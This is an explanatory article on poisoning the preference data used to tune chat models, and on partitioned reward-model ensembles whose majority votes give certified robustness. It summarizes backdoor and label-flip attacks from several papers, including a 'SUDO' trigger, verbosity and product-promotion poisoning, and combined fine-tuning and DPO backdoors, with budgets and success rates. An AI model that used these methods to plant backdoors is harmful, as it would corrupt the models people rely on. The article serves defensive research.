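# Partitioned training and reward-model ensembles as defenses against poisoned preference data

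## Preference data and what a poisoner can do with it

Developers tune chat models on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better response. In preference poisoning, an attacker inserts, alters or relabels some of these comparisons, which can steer the finished model. One defense is partitioned training, in which the developer splits the comparisons into disjoint shards, trains a separate model on each shard and combines the models' outputs. A few poisoned comparisons can then corrupt only a few of the models.

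### From comparisons to a trained model

Tuning starts from a model that has already learned to predict text. Developers first train it on sample conversations, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The result serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where "policy" means the language model that writes the responses. Developers can then use the comparisons in two ways.

The older way is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It begins with a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a numerical score $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. People supply choices and no scores, so the developer needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952:

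$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The Bradley–Terry model turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person picks $y^+$ over $y^-$. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because only the gaps matter.

To train the reward model, the developer looks for the $\theta$ that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

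$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

A comparison adds a lot to this loss when the rejected response scores close to or above the chosen one. Flipping the label on a comparison only reverses the direction in which its term pushes the two scores.

Reinforcement learning then trains the policy against the frozen reward model, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO):

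$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards high-scoring responses, and the second penalizes drifting from the reference policy. At this stage the policy writes its own responses and the reward model scores them, so a poisoned label affects the policy only through the scores. Best-of-N, a simpler substitute for PPO, samples N responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest score and trains the policy on it.

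The newer way, direct preference optimization (DPO), drops the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the reward-model loss with a different score. A response's score is now $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. This removes the separate reward-model training stage, so the attacker's labels directly train the model that users talk to.

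### What the attacker can change

The most limited attacker can only flip labels. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) assume the attacker can flip at most $B$ labels but cannot change the prompts or responses, because the party collecting the preferences normally fixes those in advance. Such an attacker might sign up as an annotator on a crowdwork site, bribe existing annotators, or run malware that submits votes in other people's names.

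An annotator who also writes the prompts can plant a secret word in them. An attacker who contributes to a public dataset that developers download has even more control, because they can supply whole comparisons, including the responses. Preference data can also come from a product's ordinary users. When *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) poisoned 10% of 2,000 feedback pairs in its DPO experiment, the planted claims appeared in 5% of the model's open-ended responses. An attacker can also leave the label correct and edit the labeled item. *DPOison-VL* (2026) describes such an attack on models that take images as well as text. The attacker alters the image imperceptibly, so a reviewer who checks the label finds a sensible preference.

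An attack's poison budget is the number of comparisons the attacker can insert, delete or alter. Papers on attacks mostly state it as a percentage of the dataset, while the guarantees for partitioned training use counts. The "harmless" part of a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, which several of these experiments use, has 42,537 comparisons, so a 0.5% budget is about 212 comparisons.

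Attackers also differ in their aims. Some want a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Others want to promote or demote something, such as a product, a political group, or a style of answer, whatever the prompt. Still others want to make the model worse in general, for instance by having it give harmful answers to everybody. This last aim requires by far the most poisoned data, as the DPO experiments below show.

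Poisoned comparisons are hard to find and delete. Wu and colleagues point out that a preference is an opinion, so there is nothing to check it against, and a strange label may come from an honest person with strange taste. Harmlessness data is even harder to filter because it is supposed to contain harmful prompts and responses.

### Attacks on models trained on all the data

The early measurements, made in 2023 and 2024 on models far smaller than today's leading ones, still shape the discussion.

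In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) took random comparisons from the Anthropic dataset, added the word "SUDO" to the end of each prompt as a trigger and swapped the labels so that the harmful response was marked as preferred. They then trained reward models with 7 billion parameters. Without poisoning, the reward model ranked the safe response higher in 73% of test pairs. With 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned, it did so in only about 42% of pairs when the trigger was present. Its accuracy without the trigger was still 74%, so a developer running the usual test would not have detected the poisoning.

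Reinforcement learning weakened this kind of backdoor attack. PPO carried the backdoor into the policy only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, or 3% if the developer ran a second pass of PPO or the attacker targeted a single topic such as murder. Rando and Tramèr also assumed that the developer reuses the attacker's prompts during PPO, which helps the attack.

Label flips alone, with no trigger and no edited prompt, can also work. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model long-winded, which costs money because providers charge by length. Among the comparisons whose rejected response was the longer one, they set aside those whose reversal would most disturb a clean reward model, then flipped the ones with the largest difference in length from the rest. With 5% of the labels flipped, the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (the word fragments a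 model reads and writes), and 73% of answers were longer than the unpoisoned model's. When the flips were drawn at random from the same candidates, only 57% of answers were longer. The random flips also raised the rate of harmful answers from 7% to 14%, compared with 10% for the chosen flips, which made the careful attack harder to notice. Wang and colleagues also tried the obvious filter, discarding the 5% of comparisons with the highest training loss, but the share of longer answers fell only to 65% and the rate of harmful answers rose to 12%.

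In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) inserted comparisons that praised or disparaged a named entity, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, equal to 1–5% of the original data. Reward models trained on the poisoned data scored the attacker's kind of response above the original preferred response in 80–95% of test pairs. A clean reward model already did this in about 65% of pairs on one dataset, built from Reddit votes, and 22% on the other. A single round of best-of-N training then doubled the frequency of the mentions the attacker wanted in most experiments.

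DPO has looked more vulnerable. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) trained a clean DPO policy and used it to find the comparisons with the widest gap between the two responses' scores. They then poisoned those comparisons by adding a trigger and flipping the preference labels. On Llama 2 7B, after five passes through the data, poisoning 0.5% of the data this way produced an average harmfulness rating of 3.42 out of 5, as judged by GPT-4. With randomly chosen comparisons, it took 4% to reach 3.43. This selection requires an attacker who can see the whole dataset and train on it, and the best comparisons for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the two other models tested. Attacks without a trigger needed far more poisoned data, and poisoning a selected 25% had about the same effect as poisoning 50% at random.

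The 2026 results are more mixed than the early ones might suggest. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested poisoning attacks on Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. Flipping 2% of the DPO comparisons, with an ordinary English sentence as the trigger, made the smallest Qwen model give a harmful answer to every triggered test question. Poisoning the reward model's data failed through PPO even at 5%, in line with Rando and Tramèr's results. But the same reward-model attack succeeded when 2% of the refusal examples in the earlier supervised stage were also poisoned, even though clean tuning with DPO or PPO had seemed to erase that earlier poison. This matters for partitioned training because members that all start from one fine-tuned model share its flaws, and splitting the comparisons does not remove them.

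In contrast, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an experiment in which 10% of the DPO comparisons were poisoned, but the attack worked on only 30% of fresh prompts for a Pythia model and 7% for a Qwen model. The models still ranked the attacker's response first on 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned training pairs, respectively. A model can evidently learn to prefer the attacker's responses without reliably writing such responses itself. The share of poisoned data an attacker needs therefore varies greatly with the aim, the model and the training recipe, and no percentage marks a safe level. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models in *PoisonBench* and found that the effect grew log-linearly with the share of poisoned data, and that larger models were not reliably more resistant.

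### Why one model gives no bound

These results all measure particular attacks, and a developer whose model withstands them has learned little about the next one. A limit on the damage that any attack of a given size can do would be more useful, but ordinary training on the full dataset doesn't provide one. Each comparison contributes a term to the gradient, the gradient updates all the trainable parameters, and every response depends on those parameters. Changing one comparison can therefore, in principle, change any output, and for a large neural network nobody has a practical way to calculate by how much.

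*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyzes the simplest case, DPO for log-linear policies, in which a response's probability is proportional to $\exp(\psi(x,y)^\top\theta)$ for a fixed feature vector $\psi$. For one comparison, let $\Delta\psi$ be the feature vector of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let $p$ be the probability that the current policy gives, through $\sigma$, to the recorded choice. The comparison contributes $-(1-p)\beta\Delta\psi$ to the gradient of the loss. Flipping the label changes this contribution to $p\,\beta\Delta\psi$, a difference of $\beta\Delta\psi$ that doesn't depend on $\theta$. Each flip therefore shifts the gradient by a fixed, known vector, and the attacker's problem is to pick a few flips whose vectors add up to the desired shift.

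In a small test on 50 comparisons from a Reddit-based dataset, flipping 7 labels left the retrained policy at a distance of 0.224 from the clean policy and only 0.012 from the attacker's target policy. The test favored the attacker because Yang and colleagues built the target so that a 7-flip solution existed, gave the attacker full knowledge of the features, and used a log-linear policy, which is much simpler than a language model.

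The same arithmetic also limits the attacker. No flip can push harder than $2\beta$, so a distant target needs many flips, and Yang and colleagues derive conditions under which no attack with $K$ flips can reach a given target. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) gives similar results for inserted comparisons, with upper and lower bounds on how many it takes to force a chosen policy. But the bounds depend on the linear structure. In a general network, the push from a flip depends on the parameters at that moment, so the sum can't be worked out in advance.

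### The idea of the defense

Partitioned training limits how many reward models a poisoner can affect, and proving that limit requires no theory of the network. For example, a developer might divide 1,000 comparisons into 5 shards of 200 and train one reward model, a member of the ensemble, on each. If an attacker flips one label in shard 3, members 1, 2, 4 and 5 still train on the same data, so they are unchanged if the training procedure is deterministic. The attack may ruin member 3. The ensemble then chooses between two responses, A and B, by majority vote. If all five members would have chosen A on clean data, the attack can reduce the vote to 4–1 at worst, and A still wins. If the clean vote would have been 3–2, one flip in the shard of a member that voted with the majority can reverse the result. The vote margin therefore limits what an attacker can change. A certificate makes this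 limit precise by proving that a given output survives every attack within a stated poison budget. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends such proofs to text generation, including preference tuning. Inserting a new comparison must not move existing ones between shards, so developers assign each comparison to a shard by a hash of its content.

If the 212 poisoned comparisons in the jailbreak experiment were spread at random over 5 shards, each shard would receive about 42, the same 0.5% as before, so every member might carry the backdoor. To guarantee that even a unanimous two-way vote would withstand 212 poisoned comparisons in the worst case, the developer would need 425 members, each trained on only about 100 comparisons.

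## Dividing the comparisons among the members

The figure of 425 members depends on each poisoned comparison reaching only one member. This is true if the developer divides the data and trains on it in a particular way, but even small departures from that procedure can make it false. The procedure comes from image classification, where Levine and Feizi (2020) used it in *Deep Partition Aggregation* to prove that a classifier's answer stays the same after a given number of changes to its training images.

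### Hashing, sorting and training

The developer first fixes the number of shards, $S$, and a hash function $h$, which turns any piece of data into a large whole number and always turns the same data into the same number. Each comparison $t$ in the dataset $D$ then goes to the shard whose index is the remainder of $h(t)$ after division by $S$:

$$D_i = \{\,t \in D : h(t) \bmod S = i\,\}, \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, S-1$$

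With 20 shards, a comparison whose hash is 7,303 goes to shard 3, the remainder when 7,303 is divided by 20. If the hash values look random and span a range much larger than the number of shards, $S$, the shards are roughly equal in size. With 425 shards averaging 100 comparisons, most would hold between 80 and 120.

Next, the developer sorts the comparisons inside each shard by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, and trains one member per shard with a fixed random seed, the number that sets the "random" choices in training. Levine and Feizi used each shard's index as the seed. They also tried one seed for all members, which the proof allows, and found small, inconsistent differences, although distinct seeds usually made the ensemble more accurate.

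The hash must depend only on the comparison itself. If the developer instead assigned comparisons to shards in rotation, inserting one at the top of the file would move every later one to the next shard and change every member. Other methods have the same flaw. Sending each new comparison to the smallest shard makes its place depend on the comparisons before it. Grouping comparisons by topic makes their places depend on the topic boundaries, which depend on the whole dataset. Setting $S$ to the size of the dataset divided by 100 is also unsafe, because one insertion can raise $S$ from 425 to 426 and change nearly every remainder. Trying several hash functions and keeping the one with the most even shards also makes the assignment depend on the whole dataset.

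Levine and Feizi allow one exception, for attackers who can flip labels but cannot add, remove or edit items. The developer can then sort the items, ignoring their labels, and deal them out in order, which makes the shards equal in size. With 3,000 shards on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, this raised the median number of label flips that a test image's classification provably withstood from 606 to 645. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the gain was at most 5 flips. These gains are small, and inserting a single item breaks the scheme.

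Training must be deterministic because the proof compares two training runs, one on the developer's dataset and one on a version with the attacker's changes added or removed. The proof holds whichever dataset is clean, so the developer never needs the clean version. A member whose shard is the same in both runs must end up as the same model. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because it starts from random values and shuffles the data. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* that without reproducible sampling and training, two runs on the same data can give different predictions even without an attack.

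The fixed seed makes the random choices repeatable, and the sorting removes the effect of the order in which the data arrived, which an attacker may be able to influence without changing a shard's contents. On graphics processors, some operations add numbers in an order that varies between runs, so the developer may also have to switch on the deterministic versions of those operations. The length of training must not depend on the other shards either, which rules out computing the number of steps from the size of the whole dataset. A constant number is safe. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, each of 20 DPO members trained for 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model trained on all the data.

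Attackers might try to choose which shard their comparisons land in. Levine and Feizi hashed an image by adding up its pixel values, and Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, found that this led other researchers to assume that an attacker can easily target a chosen member. Their alternative multiplies each number in the item by its own randomly drawn weight and takes the sum modulo a large prime $p$. Two different items then get the same hash with probability at most $1/p$. With $p$ just above $2^{48}$ and two independent sets of weights, the chance of any collision among 1,281,167 images was about $10^{-17}$. The hash values are effectively unique, so the developer can also sort each shard by them, which takes less computation than comparing whole items.

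An attacker who doesn't know the weights cannot predict which shard a comparison will go to. The certificate holds even without this secrecy, because it already covers the worst case, in which every poisoned comparison lands in a different shard. Secrecy helps against attacks too large for the certificate to cover. Placed at random, 212 poisoned comparisons would make up about 0.5% of each of 20 shards. An attacker who could choose the shards could put 19 in each of 11, a bare majority, raising the share there to 0.9%.

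### How many shards one change touches

An inserted comparison changes one shard, and so does a deleted one. An edit can change two, because the old version disappears from its shard and the new version goes wherever its own hash sends it. With 20 shards, the two versions land in different shards 95% of the time. For $r_{\text{ins}}$ insertions, $r_{\text{del}}$ deletions and $r_{\text{mod}}$ modifications, Chen and colleagues give the bound

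$$\text{shards changed} \;\le\; r_{\text{ins}} + r_{\text{del}} + 2\,r_{\text{mod}}$$

The number of shards that a flipped label can change depends on what the developer hashes. Preference datasets usually store a comparison as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, so flipping the label swaps the two responses. If the developer hashes the three texts in that order, the swap produces a new hash and can move the comparison to another shard, which changes both shards. If the developer first sorts the two responses alphabetically, the hash stays the same and the flip changes only one shard, as in Levine and Feizi's scheme, which hashes an image without its label. Sorting takes almost no computation and doubles the number of flips that a given vote margin can absorb. It also sends two annotators' contradictory labels for the same pair to the same member.

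Hashing only the prompt gives more protection, because an attacker who rewrites a response then changes only the shard that already held the comparison. The table lists the largest number of shards each action can change.

| Attacker's action | Hash of prompt, chosen, rejected | Hash of prompt and unordered pair | Hash of prompt only | Hash of annotator's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert or delete a comparison | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
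| Flip a label | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rewrite a response | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rewrite a prompt | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Insert 400 comparisons from one account | 400 | 400 | 400 | 1 |

Papers count changes differently, which makes their poison budgets hard to compare. Levine and Feizi use the symmetric difference, the number of items that appear in one version of the dataset but not the other. An edit adds two to that count, so a guarantee against 10 changes covers 10 insertions but only 5 edits. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification* uses the same count. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) counts an edit as one change, so a budget of 100 edits there is a budget of 200 changes in Levine and Feizi's count.

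### Hashing by annotator

The last column of the table shows the effect of choosing a different unit. The argument for partitioning holds for any unit, provided that each item is labeled with its unit and the developer hashes only that label. The unit should be whatever the attacker controls, which is an account if the attacker signs up as an annotator.

Suppose one malicious account supplies 400 comparisons. If the developer hashes each comparison separately, the expected number of shards it reaches is

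$$S\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{S}\right)^{400}\right)$$

With 20 shards, the account reaches all of them. With 100 it reaches about 98, and with 500 about 276, still more than half. It reaches a clear minority, about 330, only with around 1,000 shards, and then each member would have only some 43 harmlessness comparisons to learn from. If the developer instead assigns shards by hashing the account name, all 400 comparisons go to one shard, however many shards there are. Withstanding 212 poisoned comparisons took 425 members, but three would be enough if one account had supplied them all, because a unanimous vote of three keeps its majority when one member is corrupted. If the developer later discovers a bad account, only one member needs retraining.

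Hashing by account has drawbacks. At 400 comparisons per account, the harmlessness data would come from about 106 people, too few to fill 425 shards. With 20 shards, each would get about five annotators on average, but by chance some would get two and others ten. Each member would also learn the preferences of only a few people, which probably makes members disagree more often on clean data and so narrows the vote margins. If the developer vets annotators and no attacker can add or remove an account, the developer can safely sort the accounts and deal them out evenly, for the same reason that Levine and Feizi's sorted assignment is safe against label flips.

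The guarantee is also based on the number of accounts, and one attacker may control several. Ten fake accounts can reach ten shards, and malware that votes in other people's names reaches the shards of everyone it infects. The protection from hashing by account therefore depends on how well the developer verifies who is behind each account. Hashing by account also requires annotator identifiers, which public datasets often omit. Anthropic's public preference files, for example, contain only the chosen and rejected conversation for each comparison.

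The comparisons can also be divided by time. Wang and Feizi mention Temporal Aggregation, which trains members on data from different periods. It gives guarantees against attackers who start late or stay active only briefly, and it would suit a developer who collects feedback from a live product.

### Ensembles whose members share data

Developers often build ensembles without dividing the comparisons. In a same-data ensemble, every member trains on the full set, and the members differ only in random seed or starting point. Each member is more accurate than one trained on a shard, and averaging the members reduces the effect of random variation between training runs. But a same-data ensemble gives no guarantee against poisoning, because one poisoned comparison enters the training of every member. It may still resist some attacks in practice if the seeds lead the members to react differently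 to the poison, though nobody can prove that from the vote count.

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, lies between the two. Each member trains on its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, and the same item can appear in several members' samples. In the classical version, each sample is as large as the dataset, so any given comparison appears in about 63% of the samples, and a single poisoned comparison can reach a majority of the members. More generally, Chen and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible once an attacker can change enough items to reach more than half of the members.

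Much smaller samples make bagging useful as a defense. In one of their MNIST experiments, Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 members on 100 images each. A given image then appears in fewer than two of the 1,000 samples on average, and 100 edited images reach about 15% of them. For edits, the guarantee requires the gap between the vote shares of the first and second answers to exceed

$$2\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{r}{n}\right)^{k}\right)$$

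where $n$ is the size of the dataset, $k$ the size of each sample and $r$ the number of edited items. The expression in the outer brackets is the chance that a sample contains at least one edited item. The factor of two arises because a corrupted member can take its vote away from the leader and give it to the runner-up. For 100 edited images, the leading answer needs a lead of about 31 percentage points.

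Those vote shares refer to an ensemble with one member for every possible sample, which nobody can train because there are $60{,}000^{100}$ possible samples. Jia and colleagues therefore treat the 1,000 members as a random sample of that ensemble. They compute a lower bound on the leader's true share and an upper bound on the runner-up's, and the resulting guarantee holds only at the confidence level chosen for those bounds. Tightening the bounds requires training more models.

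Disjoint shards avoid the polling, with only slightly weaker protection. Levine and Feizi work out the case of 60,000 items, 50 labels per member and 200 flipped labels. Random samples would expose 15.4% of the members to a flipped label, and disjoint shards at most 16.7%. The disjoint figure is higher because it assumes that no two flips share a shard. The guarantee for disjoint shards is exact for the ensemble that the developer trained. Some schemes let shards overlap by a fixed, known amount, which keeps the guarantee exact while each comparison reaches several members.

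### What every member still shares

The proof assumes that an attacker can influence each member only through that member's own shard. Real training has many other inputs, and a developer can let comparisons leak from one shard to another without noticing.

The code that Levine and Feizi built on trained each model on a small subset of the data but normalized the images with constants calculated from the entire training set. Changing one image would have slightly altered the input to every model, so they recalculated the constants within each subset.

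Filtering the pooled comparisons before splitting them can let one inserted comparison affect several shards. If the developer discards the 5% of comparisons with the highest loss, an insertion shifts the cutoff and may change whether an honest comparison in another shard is kept. If the model that computes the loss also trained on the pooled comparisons, the insertion can change all the losses. Filtering within each shard avoids this problem, as does judging each comparison separately with a frozen model that has never trained on this data.

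Poisoning that spreads through tuning is harder to notice. A developer who tests several learning rates on held-out comparisons from the same pool and uses the best one for every member lets a few poisoned comparisons influence every member. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification* uses one learning rate per model family for all 20 members, which is sound as long as the comparisons had no part in choosing it. A developer can safely fix such settings beforehand, tune them on trusted data, or tune them separately inside each shard.

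Members can safely share some training data if the attacker is limited in what they can change. Levine and Feizi describe a variant for attackers who can only flip labels. Every member trains on all the images without labels, then learns labels from its own shard. On CIFAR-10 with 50 shards, this raised the members' average accuracy from 56% to 89%. A developer could similarly train every reward model on all the prompts and responses, without the verdicts, before training it on its own shard. This would be sound against an annotator who only picks winners, but if an attacker also wrote prompts or responses, that text would be in every member's training data.

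The members can share a starting model without breaking the proof, because the comparisons play no part in making it. The proof still shows that a few changed comparisons cannot alter the output, but it doesn't cover poison that the starting model already carries. For this reason, *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification* limits its guarantees for preference tuning to changes in the preference data. Wang and Feizi add a similar condition for backdoors, that voting protects against a trigger only if the trigger would fail when the attacker poisons no training data. If an earlier stage has already planted a working trigger, the members may agree unanimously on the harmful answer, and the certificate will then be as strong as it would be for a good answer.

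Sanderson and colleagues, who revived an early backdoor by poisoning the reward model's data, also measured how little supervised fine-tuning data an attacker needs to poison when they can also poison the DPO data. Their fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. They poisoned a small share of these refusal examples by adding a trigger sentence to the prompt and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer, then flipped some DPO comparisons containing the same trigger. In the smallest Qwen model, poisoning up to 4% of the refusal examples had no effect after clean DPO. Flipping 1.5% of the comparisons, without poisoning any refusal examples, made the model comply with 92.8% of triggered harmful requests. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the comparisons raised that to 100%.

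Sanderson and colleagues describe this as splitting a fixed budget of 1.5%, but the two percentages refer to different datasets. Half a percent of the supervised refusal examples is about 23 items. If they used the whole harmlessness set, half a percent of the comparisons is over 200, so the attacker replaced about 200 poisoned comparisons with about 23 poisoned refusal examples.

This cooperation had limits. Two attackers with different triggers helped each other much less. A clean round of DPO between supervised tuning and PPO largely suppressed the early backdoor, so poisoning the reward model could no longer revive it. The combined attack also failed on the smallest model when run through PPO.

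Sanderson and colleagues trained single models, so the effect on a partitioned ensemble has to be inferred. If all members start from the poisoned model, each would need fewer poisoned comparisons before the backdoor returned, which makes attacks beyond the certified budget easier. The backdoor could also survive in members that receive no poisoned comparisons. Clean DPO on the full dataset switched the early backdoor off, but a member that trains on a twentieth of the comparisons for a twentieth of the steps may get too little clean training to switch it off.

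A developer can extend the guarantee to supervised fine-tuning by hashing its examples into the same number of shards as the comparisons and giving member $i$ shard $i$ of both datasets. Changing one item in either dataset then affects only one member, so a single poison budget covers both. This requires a separate supervised run for each member on a fraction of the examples, and all members still share the same pretrained model.

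## Majority votes and the certificate they give

After training one ensemble member per shard, the developer has to combine the members' verdicts, and the simplest way is a majority vote. Levine and Feizi's theorem about majority votes concerns classifiers, but it applies unchanged to reward models because picking the better of two responses is classification with two classes.

### The theorem and its proof

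Given a prompt and two responses, each reward model scores both responses and votes for the one with the higher score. The ensemble picks the response with more votes. With an even number of models, the vote can tie, so the developer needs a fixed tie-break, such as picking the response that comes first alphabetically. The tie-break can't be random because the vote has to be as repeatable as the training.

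Let $n_w$ be the winner's votes and $n_\ell$ the loser's. Let $t$ be 1 if the loser would win a tie and 0 if the winner would. The certified radius is

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_w - n_\ell - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The theorem states that if another dataset differs from the developer's by at most $\rho$ insertions and deletions, an ensemble trained on that dataset picks the same response. With more than two options, the developer computes $n_\ell + t$ for each losing option and uses the largest.

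To prove it, suppose the two datasets differ by $r$ insertions and deletions, with $r \le \rho$. Because of the hashing, at most $r$ shards differ. Training is deterministic, so every other member casts the same vote and at most $r$ votes change. In the worst case, they all move from the winner to the loser, which shrinks the margin $n_w - n_\ell$ by $2r$. Because $2r \le n_w - n_\ell - t$, the remaining margin is at least $t$. If $t = 0$, the winner is still ahead or wins the tie, and if $t = 1$, it is still ahead by at least one vote.

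Suppose 50 reward models vote 38 to 12, a margin of 26. If the tie-break favors the winner, the radius is 13, because 13 switched votes produce a 25–25 tie that the original winner still wins. If the tie-break favors the loser, that tie reverses the result and the radius is 12. With an odd number of members, a two-way vote cannot tie, so the tie-break makes no difference.

If the winner gets a share $p$ of the $S$ members' votes, the radius is roughly $S(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$, so it can't exceed half the number of members. A unanimous vote of 20 members has a radius of 10, or 9 if the tie-break favors the loser. Ten comparisons are about 0.02% of Anthropic's harmlessness data, and Rando and Tramèr poisoned about 20 times as many to backdoor the reward model. Adding members raises the limit on the radius, but each member then learns from fewer comparisons, which tends to lower $p$.

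The radius is a number of corrupted shards, so the number of changes it covers depends on how many shards each change can affect. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) generalizes the theorem to any kind of training object and makes the number of shards one object can affect an explicit parameter. Dividing the radius by this parameter and rounding down gives the number of corrupted objects the certificate covers. In the 38–12 vote, a radius of 13 covers 13 flipped labels if each flip can affect one shard, but only 6 if each can affect two.

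The theorem also assumes that a single changed comparison can reverse a member's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) shows that knowledge of the members' inner workings can improve on this assumption. Reversing the vote of a reward model trained on 850 comparisons would probably take more than one flipped label for most pairs. If every member could withstand two flips, the attacker would need three per vote, and the 38–12 result would hold against 41 flips instead of 13. Using this stronger guarantee requires knowing how many flips each member can withstand, which nobody can practically calculate for a reward model built from a large language model.

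### What the certificate guarantees

The developer has one dataset, which may already contain poison, and computes the radius from the vote counts of members trained on it, without needing to simulate an attack. If the attacker made no more changes than the radius allows, the ensemble's choice is the one it would have made without the attack.

The certificate does not guarantee that the majority's choice is correct. The members can agree on a bad answer because their shared starting model has a backdoor or because honest annotators prefer long answers. Partitioning can also add errors, because members trained on small shards may make the same mistakes and agree on answers that people would not prefer.

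Chen and colleagues split a two-class dataset of bank customers into 20 shards, trained a simple classifier on each, and tested the majority vote on 10,000 further records. When each prediction is certified separately, at least 9,599 of the 10,000 provably stay the same if an attacker corrupts one shard. Only 7,788 of those are correct, so about a fifth of the certified predictions are wrong.

A small radius is not evidence of an attack, because members often split almost evenly on a pair of similar responses. A 26–24 vote has a radius of 1 or 0 even on clean data. The certificate gives the developer almost no protection for such pairs, though the choice may matter less when the two responses are nearly equally good.

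### Results on images

Levine and Feizi tested the vote on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of 39,209 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The table gives the median radius, which is the number of changes at which half the test images are still both correctly classified and certified. The last column is for the variant in which every member also trains on all the images without their labels, so the accuracy figures do not apply to that column.

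| Dataset | Shards | Average member accuracy | Ensemble accuracy | Median radius, insertions and deletions | Median radius, label flips only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 392 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 25 |
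| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 50 |

Levine and Feizi say these were the first certificates for neural networks against arbitrary insertions and deletions. For label flips, the best earlier method had a median radius of 175 on CIFAR-10 and below 200 on MNIST.

On CIFAR-10, going from 50 shards to 250 lowered the median radius for insertions and deletions from 9 to 5, because the members became much less accurate and their votes more divided. With 1,000 shards, the ensemble classified fewer than half the images correctly, so it had no median radius. The label-flip variant kept its members accurate, and its median radius came close to the maximum of half the number of members, at 25 for 50 shards and 124 for 250.

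The second MNIST row could mislead a developer who wants to partition preference data. The individual models were right less than half the time, yet the ensemble was right 93% of the time because the wrong votes were spread over nine digits. With only two responses to choose from, every wrong vote goes to the same response. If each reward model picks the better response only half the time, combining a thousand of them doesn't help unless their errors are concentrated on a minority of the pairs.

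Two-way votes can still be very robust if the members barely need the labels. Levine and Feizi trained 13,007 members on a version of MNIST with only the digits 1 and 7, giving each member a single label. The members first sorted all the unlabeled images into two clusters, then used their labels only to decide which cluster was which digit. The ensemble was 95.5% accurate, and flipping up to 5,952 labels (45.8%) would not have changed any correct answer. Better and worse responses are unlikely to form such clusters, so preference data will not give radii this large.

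Later work used bigger datasets and fewer members. Wang and Feizi trained ensembles of 3 to 16 members on 1,281,167 small images in 1,000 classes. A vote of 16 members can withstand at most 8 changes.

### Overlapping shards

Later methods get larger radii from the same amount of data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) introduces one of them, Finite Aggregation, which lets shards overlap by a fixed amount. The method hashes the training data into $kd$ small pieces and uses a fixed rule to send each piece to $d$ of the $kd$ ensemble members. Each member trains on $d$ pieces, or $1/k$ of the data, as it would with $k$ disjoint shards.

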